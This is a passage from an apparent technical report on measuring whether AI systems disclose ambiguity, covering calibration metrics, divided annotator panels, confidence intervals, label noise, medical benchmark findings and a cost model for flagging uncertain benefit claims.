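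A second system assigns a probability of 20% to every claim. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, because exactly 200 of the 1,000 claims are ambiguous. But it doesn't help the council identify those 200. It lacks discrimination, the ability to give ambiguous cases higher probabilities than settled ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the standard measure of discrimination, AUROC, as a bet. Adapted to this case, the bet is that a randomly drawn ambiguous claim has a higher probability than a randomly drawn settled one. The first system would win 82% of these bets, counting each tie as half a win, and the second would win 50%.

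The Brier score reflects both properties. It can be split into three parts:

Brier score = spread in the labels − discrimination + miscalibration

0.121 = 0.160 − 0.044 + 0.005

The spread in the labels is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.160, which is also the constant system's score. Discrimination is the average squared distance between the observed share at each level and the overall 20%. Miscalibration is the average of the squared gaps in the table. For the first system, miscalibration adds 0.005 to the score and discrimination subtracts 0.044. Lower scores are better, so it beats the constant system even though its ECE is worse.

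The same thing happens with real signals. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, had GPT-4o make clear medical exam questions vague, mainly by removing or blurring details. They then tested how well seven signals told the vague versions from the originals in four small open models. For a medical version of Llama, two of the signals compared as follows on one set of questions:

| Signal | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
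|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of sampled answers, with more weight on relevant words | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

A tester who looked only at ECE would choose the spread of answers, which barely distinguishes vague questions from clear ones. Since every question appears in both versions, a constant prediction of 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25, slightly better than the spread. The probe's near-perfect result probably overstates its accuracy, because Liu and colleagues trained it on questions that GPT-4o had made vague in the same way. On questions from an exam not used in training, its Brier score rose to 0.18. The vague questions also lack details that a user could supply, so the result doesn't show that a probe could detect unresolved ambiguity.

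### When the judges are divided

A system can also state probabilities for the answers themselves, such as a 60% chance that the council should approve a claim. To score these, test makers usually treat the majority's answer as correct. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed that this penalises a system for accurately describing a divided panel.

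Suppose a panel splits 60–40 on each of 100 claims, sometimes in favour of approval and sometimes against. A system that reproduces the panel's split exactly gives 60% to the majority's answer on each claim. It is right on all 100 claims when scored against the majority label, but its confidence is only 60%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 40 points. It could reduce its ECE to zero by claiming 100% confidence, but that would hide the panel's disagreement.

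Baan and colleagues confirmed this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hypothetical system that copied the 100 votes had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, an older language model, had a lower, and therefore better, ECE of 0.14, although it matched the votes much less closely.

One proposal is to compare the system with the panel case by case. Its main measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the panel's shares and the system's probabilities. If the panel splits 60–40 and the system gives 90–10, the differences are 0.3 and 0.3, so the distance is 0.3. After a standard correction to RoBERTa's confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the panel fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The correction led to fewer very bad predictions but also fewer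 nearly perfect ones.

The Brier score also works with a divided panel, as long as the tester scores the system against a randomly chosen judge. For a 60–40 panel, a system that gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.6 scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 on average. A system that gives it a probability of 1 scores 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.40.

| Probability given to the majority's answer | Score against the majority label | Score against a random judge |
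|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

The best score against the majority label comes from certainty, and the best score against a random judge comes from 0.6. In general, if a share *q* of the panel picks an answer and the system gives it probability *p*, the expected score against a random judge is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

A better system can reduce only the second term, as in Tomov and colleagues' formula for total uncertainty. A score of 0.24 is therefore the best possible on a 60–40 panel but poor on a unanimous one, so a report should also give the best possible score for its set of cases.

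A bad score against the majority label doesn't prove that a system reflects the annotators' disagreement, because a system that was simply wrong would also score badly. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.193 for its own method and 0.061 for the best alternative, and attributes the poor result to predictions that follow the annotators' disagreement. That explanation may be right, and the paper goes on to check it by separately measuring how far the predictions are from the share of annotators who chose each label.

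### Calibrating to the panel instead of the majority

Developers often adjust a model's confidence after training. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. A number above 1 makes the model less confident. The developer chooses the number that best fits a set of labelled cases, and the labels are usually majority votes.

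In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) first tried this on artificial data with three groups of points. Two groups had one correct label each, and in the third the labels were split 70–30. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 3.3% to 1.1% against the majority label but raised it from 6.3% to 9.6% against labels drawn from the true distribution. Someone who checked only the majority labels would have concluded that temperature scaling had improved calibration.

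They then used four collections of real images and sentences, with two models for each. To measure the ECE against the panel, they drew a label at random from each case's panel 100 times and averaged the results. The table shows one model per collection:

| Collection | No adjustment | Temperature from majority labels | Temperature from one random label per case | Temperature from full panel shares | Flexible method, full panel shares |
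|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 5.0% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| ChaosNLI | 27.8% | 10.6% | 2.8% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Skin images (ISIC 2019) | 25.9% | 18.7% | 10.1% | 9.8% | 8.4% |
| Skin images (DermaMNIST) | 34.6% | 22.3% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 3.9% |

Across all eight combinations of collection and model, the flexible method's ECE was 55% to 87% lower than that of temperature scaling with majority labels. When Tao and colleagues fitted the same flexible method to majority labels, it did not meaningfully outperform temperature scaling, so the labels mattered more than the method.

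In the real collections, unlike the artificial one, adjusting to majority labels always beat making no adjustment. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of cyberbullying severity, found a similar pattern. One measure of distance from the annotators' shares fell from 0.294 to 0.164 with an adjustment based on majority labels, and to 0.144 with one based on the shares. Retraining the model on the shares as well lowered it only slightly more, to 0.137. Majority labels are therefore useful when no better labels exist, but a poor choice otherwise.

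The third column shows the most practical result, since collecting one label per case takes little work. One label is enough because temperature scaling estimates a single number from many cases. A random judge's label may poorly reflect the views of any one panel, but the errors average out over thousands of cases. The judge must be chosen at random each time. If the same strict officer labelled every case, the adjustment would fit that officer's judgments rather than the panels'.

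A good average can also hide failures on individual cases. Suppose that the panel splits 90–10 on half of the claims and 50–50 on the other half, and that a system always assigns 70% to the majority's answer, or to either answer when the panel is tied. Randomly drawn judges agree with that answer 70% of the time, so the ECE against the panel is 0. But the system is 20 points off on every claim, and it assigns the same probability to nearly settled claims as to evenly divided ones. Measuring the distance on each case reveals this, so a disclosure test needs several judges per case even if a developer's adjustment doesn't.

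The skin image collections had no panels of dermatologists, so Tao and colleagues simulated five to nine dermatologists per image, using typical rates of confusion between diagnoses. An obvious melanoma therefore got the same expected disagreement as a doubtful one. The experiments also tested classifiers with fixed lists of labels, so they don't show whether a chatbot's stated percentages would respond the same way.

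### Whether a panel's shares are the right target

Wagner and Abend (2026) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that the share of people who choose an answer isn't the probability that it is correct. For example, if 10% of people say that the Earth is flat, a model with access to the scientific evidence shouldn't assign a 10% probability to that claim. They criticise Baan and colleagues for treating the share of people who choose an answer as the probability that it is correct.

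The objection is right for settled questions, where the share of judges who choose an answer can be far from the probability that it is correct, even when every judge is competent. Suppose a yes-or-no question has one correct answer, yes and no are equally likely before anyone votes, and each of ten judges independently has a 70% chance of being right. If seven judges say yes and three say no, the odds in favour of yes are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. The panel's share for yes is 70%, but the probability that yes is correct is about 97%.

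*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in practice, using 39 datasets of items with reference answers and labels from several people. Vote shares understated how often the majority was right, with an average ECE of 12%. Dawid–Skene, a widely used method that estimates how reliable each judge is, was overconfident, with an average ECE of 14%. This may be because it assumes that judges make mistakes independently, while real judges often make the same ones. Neither vote shares nor Dawid–Skene's probabilities can be used directly as the probability of being correct.

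The objection is weaker where ambiguity is unresolved, because there is no single correct answer that the shares could misrepresent. If eight of ten officers would approve the heating grant, 80% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that a randomly assigned officer will approve it, and a claimant might well want to know that. But that figure doesn't measure validity, which depends on which answers officers would accept.

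Wagner and Abend also note that a model can match the panel's shares and still give each user only one answer, as in the heating grant example. They prefer a single reply that describes the range of opinion.

Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, recommend using a model's distribution over answers for human disagreement and a separate estimate for the model's own errors. For a test, that means asking the system for each number separately and scoring it against the matching target:

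| What the system states | What to score it against |
|---|---|
| The chance that the claim has a second valid answer | The reference label |
| The share of officers who would approve | The panel's forced choices |
| The chance that this is the current rule | The rule itself |
| The chance that this answer is defensible | The panel's response sets |

The last row matters when several answers are valid. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 ways of estimating language models' confidence on 12,000 factual questions. As the number of correct answers rose, the models were right more often, but their estimated confidence fell. For example, if a model names each of three suitable drugs a third of the time, sampling gives each answer about 33% confidence, even though all three are right. Adding up the confidence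 in several likely answers largely corrected this. But this correction would be wrong for someone who wanted to know which drug most doctors would choose.

A report should therefore say which target each score uses. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) compares a model's confidence with four targets, including a single person's label and the human majority's, and names the target for every ECE it reports. It also points out that a low ECE doesn't show that the target is correct.

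The labels can help show whether a set of questions has one truth or several. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical check of which description fits a task better. Its model separates the difficulty of a case from a judge's lasting tendencies and from passing lapses, such as those caused by fatigue. Researchers can collect evidence for this by giving judges some of the same cases again a few weeks later. A judge who reverses a decision without a reason probably slipped one of the two times, while one who repeats it may hold a different reading or a lasting misunderstanding. Judges' written reasons are still needed to tell a different reading from a misunderstanding.

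### How many cases a test needs

A rate from a small test can be far from the true one. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, gives these 95% ranges for the 1,000 claims:

| Rate | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, all ambiguous claims | 90 of 200 (45%) | 38% to 52% |
| Detection, decision changes | 72 of 120 (60%) | 51% to 68% |
| False flags | 60 of 800 (7.5%) | 5.9% to 9.5% |
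| Precision | 90 of 150 (60%) | 52% to 67% |

If the system flagged 12 of only 20 decision-changing claims, the estimate would still be 60%, but the interval would run from 39% to 78%. The interval's width depends on the number of decision-changing claims, so adding settled claims to the test wouldn't make the detection estimate more precise.

Many researchers use the bootstrap instead, which redraws the test cases at random many times and records how much the result varies. It can fail badly on small tests. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), bootstrap intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 69% of the time with 15 cases and 91% with 100. Wilson intervals stayed close to 95% throughout. For example, if a system raises no flags on 15 settled cases, every redrawn sample also contains no flags, so the bootstrap interval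 for the false flag rate contains only 0, while the Wilson interval goes up to 20%.

The bootstrap is more useful for tests with paired cases, because the two halves of a pair share a topic and aren't independent. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling whole students, which keeps each student's answers together. A disclosure test can resample whole pairs in the same way if it has enough of them.

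*Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) calculates the standard error of the Brier score by dividing the standard deviation of the individual squared errors by the square root of the number of cases. In the example this is 0.239 ÷ √1,000 = 0.0076, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.106 to 0.136. The whole interval is clearly better than the 0.160 scored by the system that always outputs 20%.

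ECE is harder to estimate because it needs enough cases at each level of confidence. In the calibration table, the system gave 50 claims a probability of 90%, and 40 were ambiguous instead of the expected 45. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large. With only ten claims at that level, getting eight instead of nine could easily be chance, but it would add the same ten-point gap to the average. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so chance gaps don't cancel out, and small tests tend to make well-calibrated systems look worse than they are. The result also depends on how the tester groups the probabilities, so trying more than one grouping is worthwhile.

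### When the labels are uncertain

None of these intervals allows for mistakes in the reference labels. Suppose that 5% of the 800 claims labelled settled, or 40 claims, are really ambiguous. If the system flags them at its usual rate of 45%, 18 of its 60 "false" flags are correct. The actual false flag rate is then 42 of 760, or 5.5%, instead of 7.5%.

Label errors also distort calibration. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives a formula for labels whose error rates don't depend on the system's stated probability. Let *a* be the chance that the panel labels a settled case ambiguous, and *b* the chance that it labels an ambiguous case ambiguous. If a share *s* of a group of cases is really ambiguous, the expected share of ambiguous labels is

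*a* + (*b* − *a*)*s*

With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.90, a group that is 90% ambiguous will appear 81.5% ambiguous. A system that correctly said 90% would seem overconfident by 8.5 points. Adding cases only makes that wrong figure more precise. According to the paper, averaging several judges' labels or taking a majority vote doesn't in general remove the bias either. The tester needs an estimate of how often the labels are wrong, for example from a second panel that relabels a sample.

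A grader that misreads replies causes a similar problem. If it finds 90% of real flags and records a flag in 3% of replies without one, an observed false flag rate of 7.5% corresponds to a true rate of (0.075 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03) = 5.2%. But the grader's error rates are also estimates. If the 3% comes from 100 hand-checked replies, its interval runs from about 1% to 8%, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to 7%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore includes the uncertainty from both the test and the hand-checked sample in its intervals. When a model can grade thousands of replies, the hand-checked sample usually limits precision.

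The number of judges per case also matters when scoring probabilities over answers. If six of ten officers choose approval, the 95% interval for the share of all such officers who would approve runs from 31% to 83%. A system that reports 75% might be closer to the true share than the panel's 60%. *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) notes that most language datasets have only three to five labels per item, which is too few to learn how the wider group divides.

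Small panels also inflate the measured error. Even if a system reported the true 60–40 split, the expected squared difference from the shares in a panel of *n* judges would be 0.24 ÷ *n*, which is 0.048 for five judges and 0.0024 for 100. One easy check is to remove a judge from each case and recalculate the results. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) did this with five votes per item, averaging over all five possible removals, and its main results were stable. This check shows whether conclusions depend on single votes, but not how a different group of judges would have voted.

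*Threading the Needle* (2025) compared four groups of annotators who had labelled the same 15 items, and only 2.2% of the comparisons between groups gave identical shares for the answers. Exact matches are a strict test, since a group of 100 can produce shares that a group of five can't. The ranking of answers by popularity was more consistent. With a small panel, it is therefore safer to conclude that a system ranked the answers correctly than that it was off by seven percentage points.

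## What tests in medicine have found

AI models nearly always commit to one answer on contested medical questions. It is much less clear how often they also tell the user that another answer is valid, because most medical tests recorded only which option a model chose or how many expected points its reply covered. AusClinBench, the benchmark of Australian clinical rules, comes closest to testing whether models tell the user this, but on only five questions.

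### Five questions the guideline leaves open

The five questions concern points of immunisation on which the guideline gives no directive, so the right response is to say that the evidence is insufficient. Epstein paired each one with a settled question on the same topic. To pass a pair, a model had to withhold a definite answer to the open question and give one to the settled question.

Between July and October 2026, 28 models answered all five pairs. They gave a directive that the guideline doesn't contain in 115 of 140 answers to the open questions (82%), and passed only 23 of the 140 pairs (16%). Nearly all of the 117 failures were therefore missed ambiguity. At most two pairs failed because a model held back on both the open question and the settled one.

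The models distinguished somewhat between open and ordinary questions. They declined to answer 18% of the open questions, while the average model declined about 3% of the benchmark's 137 ordinary questions.

These figures are limited evidence of how often models flag ambiguity, because the models had to answer in fixed fields. A model could tick a box to decline, but it couldn't explain that the guideline leaves the question open, or make a recommendation with that caveat. The form also didn't show whether a model declined because it lacked knowledge of the rule or because it recognised that there was none. On the other hand, the prompt told models to decline when the Australian rules "genuinely do not let you answer", a hint that few real users would give. Free-text replies might therefore contain more flags or fewer.

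For these questions, Epstein reports results only from tests in which the models didn't have the guideline text. Some models may not have known that the guideline didn't address them. On the rest of the benchmark, 86% of failures disappeared once the prompt included the governing rule, so including the relevant passage might have helped here too.

The test also used only five open questions, all from one area of medicine, and another five might be much easier or harder. A 95% interval that treats the 140 answers as independent, 75% to 88% for the share with a directive, is therefore too narrow. Five questions per model are too few to rank the models.

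One general practitioner, Epstein, wrote all the answer keys, and independent clinicians have not yet reviewed them. This matters more for the five open questions than for the others, because if one were really settled, 28 of the 140 answers to open questions would have the wrong label. Epstein has already reclassified one such question. The benchmark listed it as open when nine of the models first answered it in July, but as settled by September. All nine had given the answer that the new key accepts, so nine apparent failures were relabeled as correct.

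### How a wrong key penalised the right answer

Epstein's key on acute rheumatic fever, which came from a 2017 review, was outdated, but routine checks missed the error. The benchmark's software regularly fetched each source again and confirmed that it still contained the sentence behind the key, as the old review presumably did. To notice the change, someone had to check whether a newer document had replaced the review.

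The old key marked 19 models wrong for giving the current rule and eight right for giving the superseded one. After the correction, 18 of the 19 counted as right. The other did not, because it had also ticked the box for declining. The error also affected the version of the question that included the rule, which contained the 2017 text, so Epstein discarded those 28 results.

Correcting the answer key changed each model's overall score by only 0.7 percentage points. In a disclosure test, a test maker who made a similar mistake, finding both documents but overlooking their dates, might mislabel the question as ambiguous.

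Agreement among models can't establish whether an answer key is correct. On rheumatic fever, most models were right and the key was wrong, but on one billing question, eight of nine models agreed on an answer that contradicted the official source. Widespread disagreement with a key is a good reason to check it against the source.

### Dilemmas that divide doctors

Many medical dilemmas have no rule that settles them. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) presents VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 cases that each offer two medically reasonable options. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding on both sides of the brain. Intensive care might save her life but leave her with serious disabilities. Her parents want treatment to continue, while several clinicians think it is disproportionate. Hospital policy and state law allow either continued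 ventilation or a switch to comfort care.

GPT-5.2 drafted VALUEPRISM's cases from published ones. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, often because the medical evidence or someone's right to decide already settled the matter. A second physician had to approve each remaining case without seeing the first one's assessment. Because physicians had judged both options plausible before anyone voted, VALUEPRISM is better evidence of unresolved ambiguity than a split vote alone.

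Twenty-five US physicians then chose an option in every case. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option received more than 70% of the votes. The median entropy was 0.855 (equivalent to a vote of 18 to 7), where an even split scores 1.

In January 2026, Chandak and colleagues gave each case to 12 models ten times, using a setting that allows random variation. Eleven models had a median entropy of zero, so each gave ten identical answers on at least half the cases. A model that chose at random in an 18-to-7 ratio would give ten identical answers only about 4% of the time.

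The models' answers varied no more on the cases that divided physicians most. For each model, Chandak and colleagues calculated the correlation between the spread of its answers and the spread of the physicians' votes. The mean correlation was −0.005, and the values ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. As with the split appeals, asking a model the same question again would therefore seldom reveal that experts disagree.

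The consistency doesn't seem to depend on wording. When three models answered reworded versions of the cases, their choices differed from their usual ones in less than 9% of runs, compared with 3% when the text was unchanged. Reversing the parts that expressed values, such as which treatment the patient wanted, raised the figure to 23%.

In July 2026, a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 46 of the 50 cases, compared with 40 for GPT-5.2. Its usual choice differed from GPT-5.2's in six cases, so someone who relied on OpenAI's models could have received firm advice for one option in January and equally firm advice for the opposite option in July.

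The models' choices also favor some values over others. Chandak and colleagues estimated how much weight each model gives to four values: respecting the patient's wishes, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and fairness. The patient's wishes accounted for 6% of the total weight for GPT-5.2 and 44% for the physicians as a group. These estimates are fairly rough because they depend on judgments about which values each option serves. When physicians reassessed those judgments, the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 models. If a model does favor certain values, a user who sees one answer at a time is unlikely to notice.

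### What the explanations acknowledged

These figures don't measure how often a model would flag the disagreement. The prompt instructed models to recommend one of the two options even if both were problematic, and another model then recorded only which option each reply chose, or that it refused. "Doctors could reasonably disagree, but I would continue treatment" would therefore get the same code as "Continue treatment."

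Chandak and colleagues repeated the test on ten of the models without the instruction to choose, and about 99% of replies still recommended one option. This shows that the models commit to an option without being told to, but not how often they do so without acknowledging that the other is defensible. The category for recommendations included tentative ones, and a reply could recommend one option while calling the other defensible. The prompt also still listed both options, so the user already knew there was an alternative, which a patient who only described the situation might not know.

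The written explanations provide more relevant evidence. A language model labelled each sentence in the replies to the original prompt with any of the four values it discussed. Chandak and colleagues then calculated the share of the values favouring each option that a reply mentioned, and averaged the two shares. For example, one case offers a choice between holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily and letting the patient leave. Two values favour each option. A reply that mentions both values on one side and one on the other scores

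(2/2 + 1/2) ÷ 2 = 0.75

A reply that discusses only one side can score at most 0.5. The average across models was 0.86, so the explanations usually covered both sides. A separate measure of how much text each value received averaged 0.61, which suggests that the replies gave more space to the values behind the chosen option.

A reply can mention a competing value without flagging ambiguity. For example, "Her freedom matters, but her safety has to come first" counts as discussing both sides, but the reader could easily conclude that any competent doctor would agree. A full flag would add that some doctors would let her leave, and why. Chandak and colleagues have published the models' raw replies, so other researchers could code them for flags without rerunning the experiment.

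### HealthBench's uncertainty categories

HealthBench, the large set of health conversations graded by physicians, has labels useful for a disclosure test. In a separate consensus process, physicians sorted prompts into three categories: reducible uncertainty, where context is missing or the phrasing is ambiguous; only irreducible uncertainty, where the medical question itself is open; and no uncertainty. These correspond roughly to missing details, unresolved ambiguity and settled cases.

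HealthBench scores replies to all three kinds the same way. Each conversation has a list of criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points, and a grader decides whether the reply meets each one. The score is the points earned, minus penalties, as a share of the maximum.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* compared how often physicians disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion:

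| Uncertainty in the prompt | Judged cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The paper concludes that genuine medical ambiguity has no effect on disagreement, which is true of how physicians grade replies but not necessarily of how they would answer open medical questions. For example, two physicians who would choose different treatments can still agree that a reply should describe the evidence as weak.

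Physicians seem to judge replies to open questions as consistently as replies to settled ones, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to grade disclosure. Of HealthBench's seven groups of criteria, the one on hedging also had the least disagreement, at 19.2%. The group on whether a reply should have sought more context had the most, at 30.0%. The evidence is limited because most cases had only two graders and the uncertainty categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

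A model's total HealthBench score is a poor measure of whether it discloses ambiguity. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026), a study of an offline assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, tested three models with three prompts each on 1,209 HealthBench questions. Total scores ranged from 0 to 0.25. The share of available points that replies earned rose from 0.18 to 0.41 as the models and prompts improved, while penalties stayed between 0.34 and 0.39. Ren concludes that the total in effect measures completeness. A long reply can therefore make up for a missing caveat by including more correct facts.

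The total score also did not reflect a difference in safety. One small model, Gemma 3n, scored about twice as high as another, Gemma 4. But on 312 clinical cases from Kenya, an AI grader judged between 4 and 15 of Gemma 3n's answers dangerous, depending on the prompt, and at most one of Gemma 4's. To learn about disclosure from HealthBench, a tester would need separate results for the criteria on expressing uncertainty and for the prompts whose uncertainty is irreducible.

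### When guidelines disagree

When guidelines conflict, a system has a specific second answer to report. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS) from ten sources. One test question was "Is graded exercise therapy still recommended for ME/CFS?" The UK guideline body NICE has advised against this therapy, which increases a patient's activity in fixed steps, since 2021. According to Chen, the German institute IQWiG reports low-certainty, short-term benefits of structured activity for some patients, because it assessed the same trial differently than NICE did.

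Chen compared ARCagent with Grok-4.20, the model it is built on. Without access to the sources, Grok said that the therapy wasn't recommended and cited NICE and the US health agency CDC. ARCagent gave the same advice, then reported the German finding and explained why the two bodies differ. If the German view is a valid alternative, Grok's reply was a silent commitment and ARCagent's contained a full flag. (Elsewhere, Chen describes Grok as treating the therapy as an established approach, but the quoted reply does the opposite.)

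The case may not be ambiguous. There is weak evidence that structured activity helps some patients, but that isn't a recommendation to prescribe this therapy. A panel of doctors would have to judge whether prescribing it is defensible. If none of them thinks it is, the case isn't ambiguous and Grok's reply was fine.

ARCagent finds conflicts using a hand-written list of four disputes, each with a set of trigger phrases. When a question matches a phrase and the retrieved sources disagree, the software adds an instruction to report both positions. When nothing matches, it ranks passages marked as conflicting lower in the search results, to avoid raising disputes the user didn't ask about. Disclosure therefore depends on whether the developer anticipated the user's wording. A hand-written list may work for four disputes, but it would be hard to maintain for the more than 2,000 conflicts that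 *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* found in guidance on a single class of drugs.

Chen's benchmark includes a category of questions about conflicts between guidelines. These are some of the scores:

| System | Score on guideline conflicts |
|---|---|
| ARCagent | 92.5% |
| ARCagent without the German report | 90.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4% |
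| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 87.6% |
| ARCagent with simpler retrieval | 86.2% |

Each score is the share of expected key points that a reply covers, as judged by a small Llama model. A reply can therefore score well without mentioning that the sources conflict, so the scores don't measure how often systems report conflicts. In the second row, ARCagent lacks the German report, its only document for one side of its most serious dispute, yet its score falls by less than two points.

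Ren came across conflicts by accident. The midwifery assistant searches 87 guideline documents and passes the three most relevant passages to a small model. While checking answers that seemed to contradict their sources, Ren found 16 cases in which two of the passages gave conflicting advice on the same question. Three of them appear below, with the circumstances in which the conflict would change a decision:

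| Question | One source | Another source | The decision changes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| When should a woman who vomits repeat an emergency contraceptive pill? | If she vomits within 3 hours (Hesperian, a field handbook) | Within 2 hours (WHO) | She vomits between 2 and 3 hours after the dose |
| When does active labour begin? | At 4 cm dilatation (WHO teaching modules) | At 5 cm (WHO labour guide) | Dilatation is at least 4 cm but below 5 cm |
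| When is the placenta overdue? | After 1 hour (WHO teaching modules) | After 30 minutes if staff actively manage its delivery, otherwise 1 hour (NICE) | Staff actively manage delivery and 30 to 60 minutes have passed |

For most patients, both sources lead to the same decision, so a test question would have to describe a patient who fits the last column. The conflict over labour may not be an ambiguity, since both documents come from the WHO and one may have replaced the other. Ren confirmed the wording of all 16 conflicts but leaves clinicians to judge their importance. The true number of conflicts is probably higher, because Ren found these only among answers that had failed a check.

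Ren didn't test whether the assistant told midwives about the conflicts. The assistant's instructions tell it to admit when it is unsure but don't cover sources that disagree. The check initially counted all 16 answers as errors, since an answer that follows one of two conflicting passages contradicts the other. Removing those answers would lower the affected configuration's error rate by about half a percentage point. Error rates across all nine configurations ranged from 1% to 7%. Tests of whether a model sticks to its sources therefore also need a record of where those sources conflict.

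## Deciding when to flag and what the flag should lead to

A flag takes up someone's time, because a person has to read it and often has to look into the case. It is worth raising if the harm it prevents is greater than that cost. The comparison depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that another valid reading would change the decision
- *L*, the harm of a silent commitment in such a case
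- *e*, the share of that harm that review removes
- *c*, the cost of reviewing one case

Both answers are valid, so *L* isn't the cost of a mistake. It is what the claimant loses by not learning about the other reading, such as the chance to appeal. Without a flag, the expected harm is *pL*. With a flag, the council pays *c* and (1 − *e*)*pL* of the harm remains. Flagging is therefore better when *c* + (1 − *e*)*pL* is less than *pL*, which simplifies to

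*p* · *e* · *L* > *c*

Suppose *L* is $400 and *c* is $20. If review removes all the harm, the system should flag a claim when *p* is above 20 ÷ 400 = 5%. If review removes only half of it, the threshold doubles to 10%, because each review prevents half as much harm for the same $20.

*Value of Information* (2026) applies the same logic to AI agents that can question their users. The agent estimates how much the answer to each possible question would improve its decision, subtracts a fixed penalty for asking, and asks the question with the highest result only if that result is positive. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people decide similarly, asking a question when uncertain mainly if a mistake would have serious consequences.

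### What the flags cost on 1,000 claims

In the example of 1,000 benefit claims, the system flagged 150, including 72 of the 120 in which the reading changes the decision. These are the total costs of review and remaining harm:

| Policy | Claims reviewed | Review removes all the harm | Review removes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| Use the system's flags | 150 | $22,200 | $36,600 |
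| Flag everything | 1,000 | $20,000 | $44,000 |

For example, if review prevents half the harm from the claims the system catches, the 72 caught claims still cause $14,400 of harm. The 48 missed claims cause another $19,200, and reviewing the system's flags costs $3,000.

Flagging everything is the cheapest policy when review is fully effective, but using the system's flags is cheaper when review is half as effective. The difference comes from the 850 claims that the system didn't flag. The reading changes the decision in 48 of them, or 5.6%, which is just above the first threshold and well below the second. Reviewing all 850 costs $17,000 and prevents $19,200 of harm if review is fully effective, but only $9,600 if it is half as effective. The two policies cost the same when review removes about 89% of the harm.

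A lower cut-off would do better than either. The system flagged only claims to which it gave at least a 60% probability of ambiguity, and it gave another 250 claims a probability of 20%. If the 48 missed claims are spread in proportion to the ambiguous ones, about 35 of them are among those 250, so *p* for this group is about 14%, above both thresholds. Flagging these claims too would reduce the total cost to about $13,200 with fully effective review and $34,600 with half-effective review. The remaining 600 claims have a *p* of about 2%, so they aren't worth reviewing in either case.

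A confidence threshold is useful only if the system's confidence scores vary. Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a document system that checks each new passage against stored ones and prompts a user to resolve any conflict. They accepted conflict verdicts with a confidence above 0.40. They set this threshold low deliberately, because a false alarm requires one extra decision while a miss lets a contradiction into the stored passages. But on two collections of sentence pairs, every conflict verdict had a confidence between 0.85 and 0.99, so the threshold never rejected any.

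### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that reviewers are as careful with the thousandth claim as with the first. If they get tired, or find that most flags reveal no problem, *e* falls as the number of flags rises. Even a small drop can make flagging everything cost more than using the system's flags. This happens if review is fully effective for 150 claims but removes less than about 95% of the harm when staff check all 1,000.

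Harm also varies between claims. The threshold is 0.5% for a claim where not flagging would cost $4,000, and 50% for one where it would cost $40. Harm can depend on the answer too. A pensioner whose grant the council approves loses little by not hearing about the stricter reading, but one whose grant it refuses may lose the money, so a council might set a lower threshold for refusals. The council should also count the claimant's losses, because it pays for the review while the claimant bears most of the harm, and if it considered only its own budget it might never flag anything.

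The cost of a review can depend on what else the reviewer has to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents working on several tasks that share one person's attention. An agent that searches for missing information itself leaves that person free to help with other tasks, and an agent that asks can keep working while it waits. A fixed cost of $20 per review leaves out both effects, as well as the possibility that a reviewer will change a correct answer after a false flag.

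### Asking a question

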